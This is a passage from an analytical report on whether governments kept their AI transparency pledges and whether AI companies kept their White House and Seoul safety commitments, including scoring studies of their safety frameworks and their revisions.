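However, the government itself judged that it had met the target, and its judgment could not account for tools that departments had failed to identify. The target also excluded arm's-length bodies, although the standard is mandatory for them too.

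It is hard to credit the OGP with the improvement, because the UK's next plan had only four pledges, none about algorithms (Open Government Partnership, *Action Plan Review*, 2024). When officials and civil society met to review that plan, some asked whether it "documented action as opposed to driving action" (Cabinet Office, *Multi-Stakeholder Forum Readout*, 2026). Pressure from Parliament and a mandatory rule with a deadline are more likely to explain the improvement.

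### The Dutch algorithm register

The Netherlands has included pledges about algorithms in three successive plans. It made only limited progress on its 2018–2020 pledge to develop guidelines on transparency. The next pledge, described in Open Government Partnership's *Improve government purchase and use of algorithms*, was more concrete. The government promised to develop a way to assess an algorithm's effect on human rights, improve the terms on which it bought algorithms, explore common definitions and list the tools available to agencies. Every task had a deadline in 2021.

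The IRM rated completion as substantial and the effect on openness as marginal. The government published the human rights assessment in July 2021, about four months late, but the IRM couldn't verify the work on purchasing. The small gain in openness came from an online register where agencies list their algorithms. The pledge hadn't mentioned the register, which had 109 entries in April 2023.

The government went on to promise a complete register in 2025. Open State, a Dutch transparency group, judged this unattainable in *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel* (2024). After two years, the register held 2% of the government algorithms that the group estimated to have a significant impact. This estimate is uncertain, but even if the true total were a fifth as large, the register would have held only 10%. Ministries had supplied only 4% of the entries. In 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that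 registration was still insufficient, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands*.

The current plan will do little to fill the register. Partway through, the government added three algorithm pledges with a budget of €78,710, according to Open Government Partnership's *Midterm Review* (2026). A consultancy will study what citizens want to know about algorithms, another company will develop explanatory pictograms, and a foundation will build a prototype website for information requests. The IRM rated the website's potential as modest and that of the other two pledges as unclear. The company began the pictograms in 2021, and the government has still not formally adopted them.

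### Canada's impact assessments and AI register

In its 2018–2021 plan, Canada's government promised to issue a directive by January 2019 on how federal departments use software to make decisions. It also promised an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for judging a system's risks, by that July. According to Open Government Partnership's *Digital Government and Services*, the government produced both, and the directive took effect on 1 April 2019.

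The IRM didn't rate these promises separately. They were part of one of seven milestones in a broad pledge on digital government. The IRM rated that pledge substantially complete but minor in potential impact, and gave no rating for early results. It doubted that the AI milestone had much to do with open government, because the milestone seemed mainly about spreading knowledge within the civil service. The OGP now presents the assessments as a model for other countries, so this may be another pledge that looked modest but turned out to matter.

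As in the UK, departments did not adopt the new tool immediately. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board, the department that had written the rules. It was too early for a fair test, but the report shows that the government could fulfil its pledge before other departments had changed anything.

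Canada later promised a public AI register by November 2025. The government published it on 28 November, according to its own progress tracker, the *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The government announced in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) that the register covered more than 400 systems at 42 institutions.

Whether this pledge was kept depends on whether it is judged by its milestone or its indicator of success. The milestone described a register that would explain how each model was trained, how officials checked its quality and what they did about bias. The indicator of success required only a "minimum viable product" built from existing information. The tracker marks the pledge complete by that lower standard. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries in the register. The fields it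 lists include each system's purpose, users, data sources and vendor, but none covers bias or quality checks.

They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that the register contained little information about the training staff needed, the judgement they exercised or how uncertain a system's outputs were. In their view, such a register risks letting the public see government AI without being able to contest it. They examined the register's text and did not audit the systems themselves. In early 2026 the government consulted the public on improving the register, so a fuller version may follow.

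### Completion and use by agencies

| Plan | AI pledge | Completion | Effect on openness | Use by agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 2018–2020 | Guidelines on transparency | Limited | – | – |
| Canada 2018–2021 | Directive and impact assessment, within a wider pledge | Substantial | Not rated | One assessment at an early stage |
| Netherlands 2020–2022 | Human rights assessment and better buying terms | Substantial | Marginal | Related register held about 2% of high-impact algorithms in 2024 |
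| UK 2021–2023 | Research on appeals | Complete | No notable results | None required |

Governments completed three of these four pledges. That is consistent with the 57% base rate, because if every pledge had a 57% chance of completion, at least three out of four would be completed 42% of the time. These are also among the better-known cases, from three rich countries with capable civil services, so they may not be typical.

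The last two columns are less encouraging. A small central team could meet each completed pledge by publishing a document or a tool. The pledges mostly left out the separate job of getting dozens of agencies to use it. A forecaster should therefore check whether an AI pledge promises to write a policy or to apply it, because the base rate may be about right for writing one but much too high for applying it.

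Mandatory requirements help, but agencies can still comply badly. Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about how they use AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) described research showing that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative. Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reported at the same time that the government had scrapped a promised AI advisory body.

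### Pledges at the AI summits

The summits dealt more directly with the dangers of advanced AI. They began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks, and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Much of what governments signed there was too general to score. In the Bletchley Declaration, for instance, they resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which a government could claim to be doing indefinitely.

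Six promises were specific enough to check. The outcomes below are an informal tally based on governments' public announcements, and no independent assessor has verified them.

| Promise | Summit | Deadline | Who was responsible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report on advanced AI | Bletchley | Next summit | An appointed chair, with UK staff | Interim report in May 2024, full report in January 2025 |
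| UK safety institute | Bletchley | None | UK government | Launched in November 2023 |
| US safety institute | Bletchley | None | US Commerce Department | Running by early 2024 |
| Network of safety institutes | Seoul | None | The institutes | Launched in November 2024 |
| Cooperation on testing models | Bletchley and Seoul | None | The institutes | First joint exercise in November 2024 |
| Shared thresholds for severe risk | Seoul | Paris summit | No single body | None agreed |

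The scientific report is the clearest success. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it, with advisers nominated by about 30 governments. An interim version appeared days before the Seoul summit. The full report came eight months later, which was strictly speaking late, but a second edition followed in February 2026.

The promises to found institutes were easier to keep than they look because, like many in the US open government plans, they were partly promises to do what was already planned. The British prime minister had announced the UK institute a week before the Bletchley summit, and it grew out of an existing task force.

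Joint testing started with a modest exercise in which American, British and Singaporean experts tested one of Meta's openly available models on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. The main aim was to learn why institutes got different results from the same test. By mid-2025 the network had run two more exercises, the latest on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The governments kept their promise to cooperate by running these exercises, though they had not specified how much testing they would do or which models it would cover.

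In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, with proposals due before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds and focused on making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States and the United Kingdom didn't sign it.

The New Delhi declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary initiatives, and it is too recent to judge. *Building Accountable Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which the Open Government Partnership (OGP) wrote for the summit, argued that many countries had yet to turn international AI principles into working rules and oversight. The OGP has an interest in saying so, since it offers governments a way to do this, but the Dutch and Australian records support the claim.

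### What became of the safety institutes

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada all had safety institutes by the end of 2024. Australia helped launch the network that year but announced its own institute only in November 2025.

The two oldest institutes have since changed their names and narrowed their work. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would concentrate on national security and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,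 Evaluation and Science.

None of these changes was a full reversal, but whether governments kept their promise depends on which of the institutes' functions count, as it did with Europe's company registers. Both institutes were founded mainly to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and both kept staff who could do that. Someone who had expected them to study a wider range of harms, including discrimination, could fairly say that governments had weakened the promise.

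The American institute was probably the more exposed of the two, because it began under one administration and the next rejected much of its predecessor's AI policy. It survived with a new name and a different emphasis, which suggests that an organisation with staff and technical expertise is harder to undo than an executive order. This is only one case, and the institute may have survived partly because the new administration had its own uses for the testers.

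### Whether deadlines and clear responsibility helped

Governments kept five of the six summit promises, and each of those five was assigned to a particular institution. The sixth had a deadline, but all its signatories shared responsibility for it, and it lapsed. The pattern is similar for algorithm registers. Canada's had a due date and a lead department, and was published on time. The Dutch promise of a complete register also had a date, but Open State found that agencies were looking to one another to lead.

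So clear responsibility looks more important than a deadline, although the evidence is thin. The thresholds were also the hardest of the six promises, since governments would have had to agree on how much danger was too much, and a company or country might later have had to stop something as a result. A lead institution might not have been enough to produce an agreement. It might not have been enough for the Dutch register either, which had to cover every high-impact algorithm in government, while the UK's successful target covered only the tools that departments had already found.

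Five out of six also overstates how well governments have kept their AI pledges. Three of the five successes had no specific deadline, and a fourth, the UK institute, was under way before the summit. Promises that led to a visible institution are also easier to remember and check than ones that led to nothing. For a new government AI pledge with a named lead and a modest, specific task, a forecast somewhat above 57% is reasonable. For a pledge that requires many governments to agree on a limit, the nearest precedent is the Seoul thresholds, and the forecast should be well below 57%.

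## How companies kept their 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Researchers later scored all 16 companies on what they had done.

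### What the companies promised

The eight commitments were to:

1. test models for dangerous abilities and other flaws, using both staff and outside experts (known as red-teaming)
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model
4. reward outsiders for reporting flaws
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them
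6. publish reports on what models can and can't do and how people should use them
7. research the risks that AI poses to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. help to develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about the technology.

None of these commitments has a deadline. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies were making them "immediately" and intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so most are ongoing duties.

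The July version covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and every other model available at the time. A company with weaker models could have met much of that version by doing nothing. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

### How the researchers scored them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each based on a phrase from the text, and applied them to 16 companies, for 480 scores in total. A company passed a test if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase required. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, partly so that companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish. For tests about a particular model, they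 looked only at the company's flagship.

Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the rest. The researchers call the 75.6% rate "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Two people who each awarded half of the points at random would still agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

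### The results

OpenAI did best, passing 25 of the 30 tests (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Most of the others scored between 37% and 53%, and Apple passed four tests (13%). The average is given as 53% in the published text, 54% in the paper's abstract and 52% on the journal's web page.

The table shows the average score for each commitment. The last column is calculated from the study's scores for the seven companies that signed in July 2023.

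| Commitment | Tests | All 16 companies | First seven signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 57% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% | 38% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 71% |
| Marking AI content | 4 | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 76% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 71% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 43% |

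The score for marking AI content is inflated. Eight of the companies, including Anthropic and IBM, had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and the researchers gave each of them the full four points by default. The eight companies with relevant products averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

The table's 17% average for securing model weights leaves out three points that Palantir received by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. The published text also gives an average that includes them, 22.9%. Removing all 35 default points, along with the tests they came from, would lower the overall pass rate from 53% to just under 50%.

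The 34% score for rewarding reports of flaws is probably too low. The commitment let companies either set up a new reward scheme or add AI systems to an existing "bug bounty", which pays outsiders who find security flaws. But the researchers scored each option separately, so Google got only half marks for expanding its existing scheme. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this promise, including all of the first seven to sign.

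A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, he said the bounty schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. He also said OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them.

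The study's average is the share of tests that companies passed. One way to estimate the share of commitments they kept is to count a commitment as kept if the company passed at least two-thirds of the tests for it. By that standard, the 16 companies kept 53 of their 128 commitments (41%), and the first seven kept 38 of their 56 (68%). If a company had to pass every test, the figures would fall to 18% and 29%. All of these figures include the default points for marking AI content.

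### Why the first signatories scored higher

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The first group's two-month head start can't explain much of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Apple had only five months, which may partly explain its low score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the first group's business practices better.

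Inflection's score supports that explanation. It was one of the first seven companies to sign, in July, but scored 37%, below even the September group's average. It was also the only one of those seven outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build advanced models. The forum's six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Part of the forum's advantage comes from the scoring, because membership alone earned two of the 30 points, both for sharing information. That accounts for at most seven of the 34 percentage points in the gap. A bigger reason is probably that the commitments were written with frontier developers in mind. Palantir and Scale AI mostly build products around AI models or test other companies' models, so a promise to guard model weights was less relevant to their business.

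The default points make the gap between the July and September groups look smaller, because most of those points went to companies that signed in September. Without those points and the tests they came from, the July group would have passed about 68% of its tests and the September group about 37%. The scores of the forum's members are therefore a better guide for a forecast about a leading developer than the average for all 16 companies.

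### Turning a vague promise into a test

In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse and harmful uses of a company's products. The text does not specify what empowering a team involves or how to tell whether a company has done it.

Wang and colleagues had to create their own test. A company passed if its documents named a trust and safety team and showed that the team had enough resources and authority to deal with risks. The paper's main text requires resources "and/or" authority, but the detailed criteria in the appendix require both.

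Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team carried out impact assessments before product launches, and Inflection's safety team had the power to block malicious users. OpenAI failed because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team. Microsoft, which had a responsible AI council, and Cohere, which had a "Responsibility Council", also failed.

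A different scorer could have reached a different pass rate from the same company behaviour. One could reasonably have decided that a senior committee with a say over products is at least as powerful as a team of moderators. Counting all three of those bodies would have raised the pass rate from two in 16 to five. A stricter scorer might have asked for the team's budget, or for a case in which it had stopped a launch, and perhaps failed every company.

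The researchers applied some of the other tests more strictly to one company than to another. Cohere got a point for reporting its model's limitations because it had listed the languages the model supported. OpenAI had published several safety problems with its o1 model but didn't get the point, because the researchers did not find its description comprehensive. No company passed the test on helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers decided it covered only what AI can do and not its nature, limits or effects.

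One disputed point hardly changes an average based on 480 scores, but it can change a company's result on a single commitment by a quarter or more. The overall averages are therefore more reliable than the results on individual commitments. The researchers' first recommendation is that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

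A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

This matters most for securing model weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences, and a well-protected one could score zero. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three tests without disclosing anything obviously dangerous, so the need for secrecy does not fully excuse the zeros. Meta's zero is especially hard to interpret because the commitment covers only unreleased weights, and Meta let anyone download the weights of its flagship model.

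The same problem affects the scores for information sharing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments, based on their agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Other companies may have briefed officials in private, and some may not have been free to say so.

Public reporting is the only commitment for which silence counts as a failure, so its scores are the study's best evidence of whether companies kept their word. The average score was 64%, or 76% for the first seven signatories. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which was an easy test to pass because it is also good advertising. On the other six reporting tests, the average was 58%, or 71% for the first seven signatories. Anthropic was the only company to pass all seven tests.

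High scores, by contrast, can overstate how well a company kept its commitments, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

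Excluding leaks and news reports had a similar effect. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, based on its report on o1. But Transformer cited a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had rushed its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Both accounts could be accurate, since the promise covered every major new model release within its scope and the study looked at only one. A study that judges a company by its best-documented model will tend to overestimate how consistently the company keeps such a promise.

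The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Some points were for work that began before the companies signed. Salesforce's point for protecting children was for its role in a task force, and the researchers' source for that role dated from 2019. Meta got two points for climate research and an education programme that it had described in 2022. The researchers searched for actions from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, so even the newer evidence may describe plans that companies already had.

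As with the open government plans that repeated existing policy, this makes the scores a reasonable guide to whether companies will do what they promise, but a poor guide to how much a promise changes what they do. Comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed would help measure that change, but the study covered only signatories. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show what they did differently as a result.

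### What the companies reported

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had met each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies showed more investment in safety research and progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, which hides a marker in AI-generated content. They also found less evidence in the replies of information sharing, rewards for outside reports of flaws, and public reporting.

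The study's scores mostly agree with Heikkilä's findings, except on public reporting, where the same companies did well. Heikkilä, a journalist, relied on short replies from the companies, while the researchers read hundreds of documents. Companies publish much of their information about a model in technical reports, which a press office might not think to mention.

Companies' own accounts tended to be more favourable than the researchers' scores. Meta considered its promise to share information kept because it had published material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting and required information sharing to include material that was not public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but did not make clear that it covered AI systems.

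A company's claim to have tested its models can be just as hard to check. Meta told Transformer that it did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk that the commitments name. It did test whether they could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which it suggested could be a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every risk listed in the commitments. Anthropic also kept a web page showing what it had done on each of its voluntary commitments. The researchers recommended that other companies do the same, but they did not treat the page as proof of compliance.

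### After the change of administration

When it announced the commitments, the White House promised to issue an executive order and seek bipartisan legislation, according to its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. President Biden issued the order, and the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' commitments survived because they had never depended on the order. Little about enforcement changed, because the White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments, even under Biden. The companies promised to follow them only until regulations covered the same issues, so a company could now argue that a newer law has replaced part of its promise.

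The study's final version came out in October 2025 but used no evidence from after 2024, so the small differences between its published averages don't show that companies improved or got worse. New scoring would have to recheck several points that depended on the US AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed and given a narrower role. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to the institute's consortium, and OpenAI and Anthropic each got another for giving it access to their models. The researchers have published their search scripts and sources, so others could repeat the scoring with current documents.

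## How companies kept their Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Some of them, such as xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had made no promises to the White House. The text, which the UK government announced together with South Korea, repeats the White House commitments as "current best practices" and adds several new ones. Four of these matter most here. The signatories promised to:

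1. publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025
2. set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
3. tell the public how they were carrying out their promises, unless that would increase the risk or give away too much sensitive commercial information
4. stop short of developing or deploying any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds.

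The first is unusually easy to score for an AI pledge, because it names a document and a date.

### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks companies' safety frameworks. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. That is 60% of the 20 signatories, close to the 57% base rate for open government pledges. The total was still 12 in March 2026, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues revised *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

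One list of Seoul signatories that had not published a safety framework names six companies: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It omits IBM and Samsung, which also signed and are not among the 12 companies METR lists as having published a framework, so the full number is eight.

The deadline seems to have worked for companies willing to publish a framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks in September 2024. An earlier edition of METR's survey counted 12 in March 2025, and none of the 12 was more than a few weeks late with a first version. However, xAI's first version was only a draft, and it published the final one in August 2025, six months after the summit.

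The number of companies that had published a safety framework did not rise in the year after the deadline. Governments, by contrast, caught up on about a third of the pledges that were behind at the midpoint of a plan. A missed deadline therefore seems to be a stronger sign of failure for a company than a midpoint delay is for a government.

Frontier Model Forum members, who also did best on the White House commitments, raised the 60% average. All six published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories (43%). The commitments contain no exemption from publishing for companies whose models have fallen behind, and the eight companies without a framework knew what they were building when they signed. Some of them could still argue that they had nothing to report, because the commitments cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models.

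Not every published framework included what the Seoul text required. The table uses METR's December 2025 counts, except for the last row, which combines two of METR's lists.

| What the company published | Companies | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 | 60% |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
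| Conditions for halting both | 6 | 30% |

A 2024 forecast that each signatory had a 57% chance of publishing a framework would have been about right, but 57% would have been much too high for publishing a complete one.

### Thresholds that nobody can measure

Under the Seoul commitments, companies are supposed to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk, not just list worrying capabilities. It also "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

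Most of the frameworks fail that last test. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds in the study by Stelling and colleagues, who criticize the use of phrases such as "meaningful uplift" with no indication of how much help to a weapon-maker would be meaningful. OpenAI did better with its threshold for AI that improves itself. A model would cross it if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

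No company gave a number for the probability of disaster it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This definition is clear enough about the size of the harm, but a company that accepted a 1% chance of it each year could use the same definition as one that accepted a one-in-a-million chance.

xAI's thresholds became vaguer over time. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the final version removed in August 2025. Grok 4, the model that xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them for that reason, but it does mean that nobody can now hold the company to them. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, because the final version describes some that xAI "may utilize".

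### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, also graded everything else in the 12 frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

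| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. The overall score in that column is three times the median, so most companies could promise much more by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

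The frameworks had some of their weakest scores on looking for entirely new kinds of risk, where none scored above 10%. The median score was 6% for measures against losing control of a model, where companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The frameworks did best on setting out how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, and ten scored at least 50% on this.

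The top score of 34% is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. They also graded only the text of the frameworks, so a company with strong private safeguards and a short document would score badly. The rankings are also debatable. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that used a wider range of evidence, put Google DeepMind far ahead.

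The scores are more like the IRM's ratings for verifiability and ambition than a measure of whether companies keep their word. The frameworks score low on both verifiability and ambition, which makes them easier to comply with. A company that says it "may" pause, for example, keeps its promise whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful as internal tools than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

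### Late and missing reports

The promise of openness is easiest to check when a company releases a new model. Developers normally publish a model card or system card at that point, which describes how they tested the model and what they found.

xAI had committed to sharing such results in its framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card. It published one the following month. They don't record an explanation from the company.

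Two larger developers did explain themselves, though each decided for itself when its promise applied. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, described that first release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's argument has some basis in the Seoul text, which covers only frontier models. Google's is weaker because the text has no exception for experiments that the public can use.

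These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often safety reports are late. To calculate that rate, someone would have to compare the date of every major release by every signatory with the date of its safety report. This would take fairly little work, and much of the evidence is public.

Publishing a report on time is also not enough if the report is wrong or incomplete. Anthropic has published the most for outsiders to examine, which is partly why its mistakes are better documented than its rivals'. Since early 2026 it has published regular risk reports on its models as a whole. In the August report, it disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The filters were off for 11 months, and the company downgraded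 the verdict from its February report.

The company's conduct fell short, but it was open about the failure, and a single score would hide one or the other. A company that never checked its filters, or never published what it found, would have looked better.

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research, and did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic then privately shared more evidence, including an internal review and some results from monitoring its own pace of research. METR expected the company to revise the public version. Outside review seems to have had some effect here, which cannot be said of most of the promises in this record.

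The reviewers' independence has limits. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or blocked its publication, but did neither. For a later and much deeper investigation, METR won the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, and Anthropic had done so.

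### What companies changed in their frameworks

The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they announce the change and give their reasons, so revising a framework doesn't in itself break a promise. The revision may still be a reversal, in the sense used for open government pledges, if it removes something the old version guaranteed. Stelling and colleagues found that some promises had weakened without a clear justification, and that without change logs it was hard to tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

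Anthropic keeps a change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The early revisions mostly added detail. Anthropic says that in 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help a moderately well-resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two, one for models that could do the work of entry-level researchers and the other for models that could dramatically speed up progress.

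Anthropic made a major change to its safety framework in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy dropped Anthropic's pledge to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless the company could be confident that the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

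An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true, and Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from the previous version under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without them. But the employee also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was binding. A critical response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how much the company benefited from people who relied on that impression, perhaps including some who chose to work there.

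The Seoul text is the harder problem for Anthropic because its promise to halt has no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that the text allows approaches to "evolve" as long as companies explain why, and it did explain. But that reading would let a signatory drop any of the promises by publishing a good enough reason.

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish its risk reports and submit some of them to outside review, and it added a roadmap of dated goals. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, a system for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's reward scheme for outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with reward schemes the company ran between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success,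 but it had written down in advance what would count. The open government record suggests that a signatory will keep a pledge like this one, which was specific, dated, within one organisation's control and probably already under way.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second requires a written report on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, in addition to one on its capabilities. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, which OpenAI said it could handle through its rules for how models behave and how customers use them. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy already had a similar clause, so each company could cite the other's lower standard as a reason to lower its own.

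Google DeepMind's changes have mostly widened its framework's scope. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. By version 3.0, in 2025, it also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. But Google DeepMind promises less in the new parts than in the old ones. It calls its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory" and does not set a rule for how much risk is acceptable under them.

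Of the three companies, one dropped its central promise less than two and a half years after making it, one loosened its framework in some places and tightened it in others, and one mainly added to its framework. Three companies are too few to establish a reversal rate, just as the United States alone was for open government pledges. Their records suggest that the burdensome promises are the ones at risk. None of the three has stopped testing models or publishing a framework.

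### Whether any company has had to halt

The promise to halt applies only if a model reaches a threshold and the company finds that it can't bring the risk back down.

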